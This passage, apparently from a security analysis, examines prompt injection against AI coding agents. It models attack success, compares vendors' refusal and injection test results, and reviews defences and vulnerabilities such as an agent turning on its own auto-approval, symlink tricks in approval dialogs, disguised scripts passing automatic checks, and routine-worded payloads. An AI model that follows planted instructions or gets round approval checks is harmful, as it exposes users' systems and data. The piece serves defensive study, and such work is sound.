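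Whether a request for administrator rights is improper depends on who owns the computer. A user who makes one on a hosted service is attacking the company that runs it, but a developer may have a good reason to make one on their own laptop. If the request comes from a planted file, the developer is the victim. The interpreter-abuse test covers only the hosted service, though a model that refused there might also refuse a request from a file.

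Bhatt and colleagues see refusal as a layer of protection on top of a hardened sandbox. They think no one can guarantee that a model will never write malicious code for its interpreter.

### Where a refusal can stop an injection

For an indirect injection to succeed, four things have to happen:

- The agent reads the planted text.
- The model takes the text as an instruction to follow.
- The model doesn't refuse the instruction as harmful.
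- The agent's permissions and sandbox allow the action.

If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the chance of success is their product:

P(success) = P(read) × P(followed) × P(not refused) × P(permitted)

Compliance tests provide evidence only about P(not refused). Injection tests often fix the first link, whether the model sees the attack, and the last, whether its action is carried out. For instance, Anthropic's browser test uses only environments in which the model always sees the attack, and Liu and colleagues let agents run any command without approval. With both links fixed, the success rate depends on the two middle links, and a low rate doesn't show whether the model ignored the planted text or refused because of its content.

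An invented example shows how much the refusal link can matter. Suppose an agent reads the planted text 90% of the time, follows it 50% of the time and has permission to act 80% of the time. These three links multiply to 0.36. For the refusal link, take the results of Anthropic's Claude Code test, in which Sonnet 4.6 refused 76.60% of malicious requests and Sonnet 5 refused 92.37%. They completed 97.33% and 91.55% of the legitimate tasks, respectively. If the models treated planted text in the same way as a user's request, attacks would succeed at these rates:

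| Payload | Sonnet 4.6's refusal behaviour | Sonnet 5's refusal behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Looks malicious | 0.36 × 0.234 ≈ 8% | 0.36 × 0.076 ≈ 3% |
| Looks routine | 0.36 × 0.973 ≈ 35% | 0.36 × 0.916 ≈ 33% |

Better refusal cuts the success rate of openly malicious payloads by about two thirds but barely affects that of routine ones. The small gain in the second row comes from over-refusal, since the model blocks a few more attacks only by also blocking more of the legitimate requests that resemble them.

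An attacker who can choose the wording will therefore aim for the second row. Liu and colleagues removed adversarial words from their payloads for this reason, and Fu and colleagues' vaguer wording got two attacks past products that had blocked the explicit commands. But the commanding heading in Liu and colleagues' payloads didn't make the requested actions any less harmful, so it must have acted mainly on P(followed).

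The links partly depend on each other. An openly malicious request may lead the model to treat the whole file as untrustworthy and stop following its harmless instructions too. The surrounding code can also make the model less likely to refuse. In Saha and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 complied with a third of malicious tasks in an empty workspace but nearly all in an unfinished project. A refusal rate measured on plain requests is therefore only a rough guide, even to the link it measures.

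You can infer even less about compliance from good results on injection tests. An agent that obeyed its user and ignored everyone else would get a perfect injection score and would also write malware for any user who asked.

### Malicious requests in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has tested coding agents for malicious use since the first Claude 4 models. The oldest test has 150 prohibited coding requests. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had refused all but one of them and that the test was now useful only for noticing sudden declines.

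A second, harder test uses the tools of Claude Code. In February it had 49 malicious prompts, including requests for malware, code for denial-of-service attacks and software for monitoring people without their consent. Another 61 prompts were dual-use or harmless, such as running network reconnaissance tools or analysing the results of a penetration test. Each prompt ran ten times. Sonnet 4.5 had refused 98.7% of the requests in the older test but only 63.06% in this one, so the choice of malicious requests can change a refusal rate by more than 35 points.

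Anthropic then repeated the test with two text-based safeguards. One was Claude Code's system prompt with additional instructions. The other was a reminder, attached to the contents of each file the model opened, to consider whether the file was malicious.

| Model | Malicious refused, no safeguards | Malicious refused, with safeguards | Legitimate completed, no safeguards | Legitimate completed, with safeguards |
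|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.20% | 99.59% | 91.75% | 95.59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.80% | 97.35% | 93.07% | 96.52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.06% | 95.10% | 96.56% | 98.20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.39% | 96.73% | 84.92% | 86.07% |

The safeguards increased refusals of malicious requests and also helped every model complete more of the legitimate ones. This is surprising, because models that refuse more usually complete fewer legitimate requests. Perhaps the added instructions clarified which kinds of security work are acceptable, but Anthropic doesn't explain the result. The safeguards also removed most of the differences between the models. Opus 4.6's refusal rate was 20 points higher than Sonnet 4.5's without the safeguards, but less than 5 points higher with them. The refusal rate of a model tested without safeguards is therefore poor evidence of how the product behaves,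 at least when the vendor adds instructions like these.

These safeguards are separate from the classifiers used in the injection tests, so "with safeguards" may not mean the same configuration in two tables of the same card. The file reminder might conceivably make a model less likely to follow planted instructions, but Anthropic gives no injection results for it.

By June, Anthropic had increased the malicious set to 61 prompts and made Claude Code's system prompt part of the standard test, while leaving out other safeguards. On this version, Sonnet 5's refusal rate for malicious requests was about 16 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.6's. The failure rate on legitimate tasks also rose, from 2.67% to 8.45%. Anthropic calls the increase in over-refusal "slight", which is fair in percentage points, but a security professional would have noticed about three times as many failures.

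Sonnet 5's caution seems to be concentrated in this area. Anthropic also ran a broader test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, and found that Sonnet 5 refused only 0.59% of them. A model can refuse most malicious requests without refusing many legitimate ones. Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of the malicious requests, 2 percentage points less than Sonnet 5, and completed 99.64% of the legitimate tasks.

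### Whether the two properties improve together

Anthropic's cards can be used to compare both properties for eight models. The table's injection column gives the share of attacks by Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, that succeeded in coding environments. The models used extended thinking and had no added safeguards against injection.

| Model | Card | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate tasks completed | Successful injection attempts |
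|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2026 | 63.06% | 96.56% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 77.80% | 93.07% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 83.20% | 91.75% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | June 2026 | 76.60% | 97.33% | 12.71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 89.42% | 99.82% | 7.03% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | 90.25% | 99.64% | 0.45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | 92.37% | 91.55% | 0.31% |
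| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 89.00% | 99.82% | 0.56% |

The February results can't be compared with the later ones, because Anthropic changed the malicious prompts and the standard system prompt, and Shade is designed to keep improving. Among the three models tested in February, those that refused more malicious requests also resisted injection better. But two unrelated rankings of three models would match exactly one time in six. These are also successive models from one company that was working on both problems, so both properties could have improved without either affecting the other.

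Refusals also rose from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and injection success fell from 12.71% to 0.31%. Anthropic warns that these injection figures exaggerate the improvement, because Shade had trained against Sonnet 4.6. A fairer comparison comes from a bug bounty run with Gray Swan, in which people attacked both models without knowing which was which. In the coding scenarios, their success rate was 3.3% against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.1% against Sonnet 5. The improvement looks real, although the bounty had only four coding scenarios.

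Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are the most informative pair to compare. They refused malicious requests at almost the same rate and completed the same share of legitimate tasks, but injection attempts succeeded about one-twelfth as often against Opus 5. Both models still complied with more than a tenth of the malicious requests, so Opus 5 had room to improve on refusals too. Whatever Anthropic did to make Opus 5 resist injection doesn't seem to have changed its willingness to help a malicious user.

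Results from agents that operate a computer through its screen support the same conclusion. Anthropic gave the models 112 harmful tasks of this kind, and Sonnet 5 refused 84.68%, compared with 84.82% for Sonnet 4.6. Injection success in the corresponding test fell from 12.0% to 2.25%. Sonnet 5 therefore improved on Sonnet 4.6 in both refusals and injection resistance in coding, but only in injection resistance in computer use. The Opus models showed the opposite pattern, with both measures improving in computer use, where refusals rose from 81.70% to 93.75% and injection success fell. Anthropic attributes the rise in refusals mostly to tasks that involved collecting information about private individuals or producing fraudulent documents. Learning to refuse these tasks would do little to help a model recognise a planted instruction.

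Any correlation calculated from so few models would be fragile. The four models in the July card form six pairs, and in five of them the model that refused more also resisted injection better. If refusal and injection resistance were unrelated, at least five pairs would still fit this pattern one time in six. One refusal rate is also in doubt, because Anthropic reported 95.24% for Opus 4.8 in June and 89.42% in July. With the June figure, only three of the six pairs fit the pattern, as expected by chance.

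Anthropic attributes such changes to updates to the test, but the figures for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 are the same in both cards, to two decimal places. Opus 4.8's score moved by nearly 6 points, more than the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates among July's four models. A change of that size isn't surprising with 61 prompts, because a refusal rate near 90% has a margin of error of up to about 7.5 points if the ten runs of each prompt tend to turn out alike.

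Tests of the same property can also disagree. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model in an automated audit, although it had the lowest refusal rate of the four models in the Claude Code test. In the injection tests, Shade succeeded about 23 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5, but people in the bug bounty succeeded against each model in 0.19% of attempts across all types of task.

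CyberSecEval 2 also measures both properties, for an older and more varied group of models. Bhatt and colleagues report an average compliance rate of 28% for cyberattack requests and, in the introduction, an injection success rate of 28%. The rates match by coincidence, since they come from different sets of prompts. The paper plots compliance against false refusals but not against injection success.

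Their explanations suggest that the two properties have different causes. They attribute the fall in compliance since 2023 to safety training, but note that code-specialised models still tended to comply more often. In the injection test, size seemed to matter more. GPT-4 and the models with 70 billion parameters usually did better, possibly because they were better at following the system prompt and telling the user's instructions apart from a third party's text. These are guesses about models from 2024, but they fit the later finding that Opus 5 improved on one property and not the other.

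### Putting the same request in both places

Compliance tests and injection tests are hard to compare partly because they use different requests. If a model refuses 90% of the requests in a compliance test and resists 99% of those in an injection test, we can't tell how much of its resistance to injection comes from refusing harmful content. A better test would use each request twice, once in the user's message and once in a planted file, and ensure that the assistant always reads the file and has permission to run every command.

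The chain then becomes simpler. A user's instruction is one that the model should follow, so the share of user requests it carries out is an estimate of P(not refused). The share of planted requests it carries out is P(followed) × P(not refused). Dividing the second share by the first leaves P(followed), the part that depends on who is asking:

P(followed) ≈ share carried out when planted / share carried out when the user asks

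For example, if a model listed the environment variables for 98 of 100 users who asked and in 49 of 100 runs with a planted file, P(followed) would be 49/98, or 0.5. If it created a hidden administrator account for 8 of 100 users who asked and in 4 of 100 runs with a planted file, P(followed) would also be 0.5. The second attack succeeds far less often, but the model is equally likely to treat the planted instruction as if it came from the user. An attacker who found a harmless-looking way to ask for the account could therefore expect to succeed about half the time.

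The division is valid only if a model refuses a harmful request equally often wherever the request appears, which may not be true. Testers would also have to subtract the runs in which the agent would have acted without any request, as with the environment variables.

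## Defences against injection and how they fail

An indirect injection succeeds only if the agent reads the planted text, follows it, doesn't refuse it and has permission to carry it out. Developers can defend at any of these steps. A filter can remove planted text before the model reads it, training can make the model less likely to follow it, and security instructions can make a refusal more likely. Restrictions in the software around the model limit what the agent can do after an attacker has fooled it.

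The first three kinds of defence depend on a language model interpreting text correctly, so an attacker can search for wording that defeats them. Software restrictions don't have this weakness, but they hinder useful work. Programmers also make mistakes when building them, as the makers of most major coding assistants discovered in 2025 and 2026.

### Training the model to rank its sources

According to Maloyan and Namiot, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above outside content. The method needs no extra check while the agent works, and it protects every product that uses the model. But only someone who can retrain the model can apply it, so a company that uses a model through an API has to accept whatever resistance the developer trained into it.

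Training has probably helped a lot, since Shade succeeded less often against Claude Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8. Academic methods have reportedly achieved even larger gains. According to Maloyan and Namiot, SecAlign cut attack success from 96% to 2% by training a model to prefer answers that ignore planted instructions. StruQ brought it below 2% by giving instructions and data separate channels in the model's input.

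Low attack success rates tend to rise when attackers know the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports bypassing 12 defences, including StruQ and a successor to SecAlign. Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the 12, although the rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

That doesn't make training worthless, since a real attacker often has to get past several defences at once.

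### Filters and reminders

A filter examines each tool result before the agent's main model reads it. The simplest filter is a detector, a classifier that flags text resembling an injection. A sanitiser uses a second language model to rewrite the result without the suspicious instructions. Developers can also help the main model interpret unfiltered results, either by marking outside text with special characters, a method known as spotlighting, or by repeating the user's request after it.

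*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares these defences on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o running the agent. The comparison also includes a tool filter, which removes tools that a task doesn't need, and CaMeL, which restructures the whole agent.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate (share of attacked cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
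| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Spotlighting | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Repeated request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Tool filter | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Sanitiser | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |

The CaMeL row repeats its developers' published figures, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce them.

The detector stopped most attacks but halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed, presumably because it flagged many harmless tool results. For most developers, the lost work would far outweigh the protection. Suppose that one task in 1,000 contains an attack. Over 2,000 tasks, the detector would prevent about one successful attack on average, and the agent would fail at about 830 tasks it would otherwise have completed. Anthropic's probes may offer a better trade-off, but the company hasn't published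 how many false alarms they raise.

In the table, repeating the request halved the attack success rate, but more than a quarter of the attacks still worked. The number of completed tasks rose slightly, within the margin of error.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues take the sanitiser's perfect score partly as a sign that the benchmark is too easy. The attacks in this comparison used one standard phrasing that nobody had adapted to the sanitiser. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 16.3% of attacks got past it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues explain that several of the attacker's goals there were harmless operations, so the sanitiser left them in. An injected instruction to list environment variables could get through for the same reason.

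Coding would probably be harder for a sanitiser than the office and banking tasks in AgentDojo, because a coding agent needs some outside instructions, such as the steps for reproducing a bug. The sanitiser has to keep these instructions for the agent to do its task, but keeping them may let an attack through. The sanitiser is also a language model that reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to mislead it too.

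### Security instructions in the system prompt

A company that can't retrain its model can still write security rules into the system prompt, as Wu and colleagues did with SkillShield in August 2026. Their rules take up at most 10,000 characters, or about 2,400 tokens. The rules make up 2.4% to 12% of the tokens in a ten-step session and don't require a second model.

The limited space makes the rules less effective. When one document covered all 27 categories of harmful command, 43.6% of the malicious requests still succeeded, about as many as with the Llama Guard 3 filter. The rate fell to 14.5% when the researchers used a separate document for each category and tested it only on that category. But few people who run a general coding agent know in advance which kind of attack to expect.

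Some of the loss was avoidable. For documents covering a group of related categories, Wu and colleagues pasted the separate rules together and cut the result to the same length, instead of having a language model merge them. Attack success fell from 36.2% to 26.5%, apparently because the merging had removed specific details, such as the names of dangerous commands and files.

With a broad set of rules based on past failures, the attack success rate against gpt-oss-120B fell from about 67% to 7.4%, although the model refused only 0.1% of the harmful requests. Nearly all of its attempts failed. The rules may have steered it away from the harmful action without an open refusal, or the extra text may have made it worse at using its tools, which would also hurt ordinary work. The researchers' test on 731 harmless tasks would not reveal that harm, because they counted refusals and did not check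 whether the agent could finish the tasks.

SkillShield's value against injection is also unknown. Wu and colleagues hoped it would help because its rules stay in effect while the agent reads project files, but their benchmark doesn't distinguish planted instructions from the user's own. The rules begin with an instruction to refuse a harmful *user* request entirely, and an agent that refused planted instructions the same way would abandon its user's task. A payload that looks routine would probably get past the rules.

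### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, accepts that planted text may fool a model and limits the consequences. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the agent between two models, only one of which can decide what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
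2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result in a variable, and the privileged model never sees the contents.
3. If the plan requires information from an outside text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
5. Before a tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

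In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, the plan is to read the messages in a channel, find Bob's email address in them, and send him the time of a meeting. An attacker who posts in the channel might get the quarantined model to return a false address. But the attacker can't add a step to the plan, such as forwarding the whole channel, because the model that writes the plan never reads the messages. The false address is also labelled untrusted, so a policy can stop the agent from sending anything to it.

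CaMeL's zero in the table is more convincing than the sanitiser's because this protection doesn't depend on the attacker's wording. However, its effectiveness varies with the policies, and it covers actions better than content. For example, if a plan has the quarantined model write a function based on an outsider's documentation, text planted in that documentation could still make the function insecure without changing the plan.

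Estimates of how many tasks CaMeL can complete vary widely. Maloyan and Namiot report that it solves 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite 53.6%. In a run for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed 29 of 97 tasks (29.9%), compared with 59 for the SecureClaw system. Differences in the underlying models may explain some of this variation. The SecureClaw run also needed an adapter to connect CaMeL to the benchmark, which could have caused additional failures. Both of the lower figures appear in papers that promote a rival defence.

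Attacks hardly affect how many tasks CaMeL completes. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' table, its rate is about 54% either way, whereas the undefended agent drops from 83% to 50%. CaMeL would therefore complete more work overall if attacks were common enough. With *q* as the share of tasks that contain an attack, the two agents do equally well when:

83.0 − 33.0*q* = 53.6 + 0.9*q*

This gives *q* ≈ 0.87, so almost nine tasks in ten would have to contain an attack. A company that adopts CaMeL at this level of performance would get less work done in exchange for preventing harm.

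This design is hard to apply to programming because the privileged model has to write the plan in advance, without access to the contents of the untrusted text. The plan can include branches, and a tool result can determine which branch the program takes, but no result can add a new one. Such a plan is enough for sending a message to Bob, but a programmer who is debugging reads an error, decides what to look at next, and changes course several times. None of the figures above covers coding tasks, so CaMeL's penalty for a coding agent could be higher than any of them.

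The protection can also break down when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent coordinated a second that read a database and a third that sent messages. All three used CaMeL, but without any policies. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider as well.

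The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan. A policy against sending private data to outsiders might have blocked the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by having agents pass data to each other separately from instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The gap left by protecting agents individually therefore matters mainly when an attacker targets it. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, but the loss was modest for the strongest of the five models tested.

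CaMeL checks policies one tool call at a time, so a plan that breaks a rule may run for a long time before the interpreter stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by converting the plan into a simplified model of every path the program could take, then checking all the paths before anything runs. This allows rules about order, such as requiring a person to approve a step before the agent takes it. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and revises the plan. The simplified model treats loops cautiously, so the check may reject some safe plans.

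### Least privilege, sandboxes and network limits

Developers can restrict an agent without redesigning it by applying the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. AgentDojo's tool filter is a simple version, in which the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside text. The filter reduced the attack success rate from 57.7% to 6.8%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 83.0% to 73.1%. It can't stop attacks that misuse a tool the task needs.

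A coding agent can do almost anything through one tool, the command line, so useful restrictions have to be narrower than a list of tools. The best ones remove one of the three conditions that make data theft possible. To set them, the developer has to predict what the task will require, and will sometimes get it wrong.

A sandbox restricts everything the agent runs, including scripts that neither the model nor the user has examined. It is the best protection against a poisoned skill or set-up script, where the malicious action looks like part of the job. If the sandbox contains no passwords and can't reach the network, a hijacked agent has little to steal and no way to send it out.

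Completely isolating an agent in a sandbox is seldom practical, because it has to download packages, read documentation and save its work. Developers therefore usually allow certain network addresses, and an attacker may be able to send data out through one of them, as in the Comment and Control attacks. A sandbox also doesn't prevent the agent from writing a backdoor into the project, which the developer will later run outside the sandbox.

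### Faults in approval and plug-in systems

Human approval is often the last check before an agent acts. It takes the developer's time and attention, and it works only if the approval system is sound, which was not the case in several products.

GitHub Copilot could edit the settings file that controlled its own approvals. Maloyan and Namiot explain that an instruction planted in an issue or code comment could get Copilot to turn on auto-approval, a flaw tracked as CVE-2025-53773. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025 by requiring the user to turn on auto-approval explicitly. The model could still follow a planted instruction, but the instruction could no longer use this flaw to bypass the user's approval.

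Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, describes a fault in how six assistants handle symbolic links, which are files that redirect anything written to them to another file. A malicious project can contain a link with a harmless name that leads to the file controlling remote login to the developer's computer. The assistants followed the link out of the project folder because they checked the link's own location but not where it led.

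The approval dialogs made this worse. Cursor, Google's Antigravity and Claude Code asked for permission but showed the name of the link instead of the file it pointed to. In Claude Code's case, the model's reasoning had identified the file as a system configuration file, but the dialog left that out. Windsurf and Amazon Q changed the file first and then offered to undo the change, while Augment did not ask at all. Wiz recommends that vendors work out the real destination before asking, warn the user if it is outside the project, and write nothing until the user agrees.

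The Hacker News reports that another company, Adversa AI, had described the same pattern in May under the name SymJack, in products including Copilot and Grok Build. There is no sign that criminals have used this pattern, but they have used a related weakness, in which an assistant acts on a project's configuration files as soon as the developer opens the project. In June 2026, the Miasma worm planted such files in a Microsoft repository so that its code would run in Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini. GitHub disabled 73 affected repositories.

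An automatic check that replaces human approval can mistake a malicious command for a safe one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* covers a July 2026 demonstration by Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute. The user asks Claude Code or Codex to check an open-source library for security problems, with the agent set to run commands without approval if they seem safe. Text in the library presents a script as part of the project's normal security checks. The agent runs the script, which starts a malicious program.

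The automatic check approved the script based on evidence that the attacker had written. The script mentioned familiar tools, and a decoy source file made the malicious program seem legitimate. The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 had done very well in Anthropic's browser test with auto mode on, so a check can succeed in one setting and fail in another.

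Fixing this is harder than fixing a misleading dialog, because there is no single line of code to correct. A vendor can train the check on such attacks, but an attacker can then change the disguise. For now, it is safer to examine unfamiliar projects in a sandbox without credentials, even when looking for security problems.

Plugin4Shell, the most recent of these faults, works without deceiving a model. Careful developers "pin" a plug-in to one reviewed version by recording a long identifier for that version. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), researchers at the security company AIR found that four coding agents requested the pinned version but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plug-in's repository could give different code the same name as the identifier, and the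 agent would install that code. Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins in the background by default, so the victim didn't have to do anything.

The fix is to check the downloaded code against the identifier. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* explains that the agent has to do this, because the mix-up occurs on the user's computer, beyond a marketplace's control. GitHub responded that its site doesn't allow names that imitate these identifiers. That protects plug-ins hosted on GitHub, but AIR points out that Copilot can also install plug-ins from other sites, some of which allow such names.

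This table gives the status of the two most recent software faults when their reports came out, in July and September 2026. A dash means the reports don't list the product as affected.

| Product | GhostApproval (July) | Plugin4Shell (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Disputed, but current versions show a warning | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | – | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | – | No fix |
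| Gemini CLI | – | No fix planned; Google has retired the product |
| Google Antigravity | Fixed | – |
| Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0 | – |
| Amazon Q Developer | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 | – |
| Augment | No fix | – |
| Windsurf | No fix | – |

Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to Antigravity. Anyone who keeps the old product will remain exposed.

### Whether a misled user has given consent

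Anthropic rejected Wiz's report on GhostApproval. When users start Claude Code in a folder, they have to confirm that they trust the folder, and in Wiz's demonstration the user then also approved the edit. Anthropic argues that someone who has made both decisions is responsible for the result, and that Claude Code therefore shouldn't be expected to protect against such an attack.

Wiz replies that consent requires accurate information. A user who sees the name of a harmless settings file can't make a meaningful decision about a change to the login file. Wiz describes such consent as "formally present but substantively empty", though it doesn't claim to have the definitive answer. Wiz also has a commercial interest, because it sells software that detects these attacks.

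Anthropic is right that a user's decision to trust a folder has to matter. A developer who downloads a stranger's project and runs its installation script takes a similar risk without any AI, and few people would blame the command line. But Claude Code still asks about individual edits because a trusted project may contain something the user wouldn't want, and the question is useless if it names the wrong file. Claude Code's model had already identified the real target, so showing it to the user would have taken little extra work.

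Other vendors have mostly sided with Wiz. AWS, Cursor and Google treated GhostApproval as a vulnerability and fixed it. AWS also issued a security notice for a separate flaw, in which Amazon Q could run commands from a malicious project's configuration file after the user had trusted the workspace. In that case, at least, AWS still considered itself partly responsible for security after the user had granted trust.

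Anthropic's product has changed in the same direction, whatever the company's formal position. Wiz found that versions 2.1.173 and later identify the real file and warn the user. Anthropic says it added the warning in version 2.1.32 as part of its own security work, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. That is hard to reconcile with Wiz's listing of the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Perhaps the early warning didn't cover every case.

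### What official guidance asks of developers

In a December 2025 article by David C, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises developers to plan for injections that succeed. They should make attacks harder where they can, but not rely on a product that promises to stop every attack. The main protection should come from ordinary software that limits what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. Developers should also log the model's activity, including failed tool calls, which may be the first sign that someone is testing an attack. If they can't accept the remaining risk, they should consider not using a language model for that job.

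The article's most specific advice is that a model reading text from an outsider should have no more access than that outsider. A coding agent's session that has read a public issue should therefore have only the rights of a member of the public. It could post a comment, but it couldn't open private repositories or use the project's publishing keys. This rule would have stopped the leaks that Invariant Labs and Noma Security demonstrated, as well as the attack that Khan described on Cline's issue-sorting job.

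Under this rule, an agent with a stranger's access can't fix a bug in private code. Having one agent summarise the issue and a second, with more access, act on the summary would get around this limit, but it could still let an injection through. Peters-Gill and colleagues' attack used this kind of handover, and the planted instruction survived in the summary. To prevent this, the second agent would have to receive the summary as data, separate from its instructions, or a person would have to read the summary first and decide what the agent should do.
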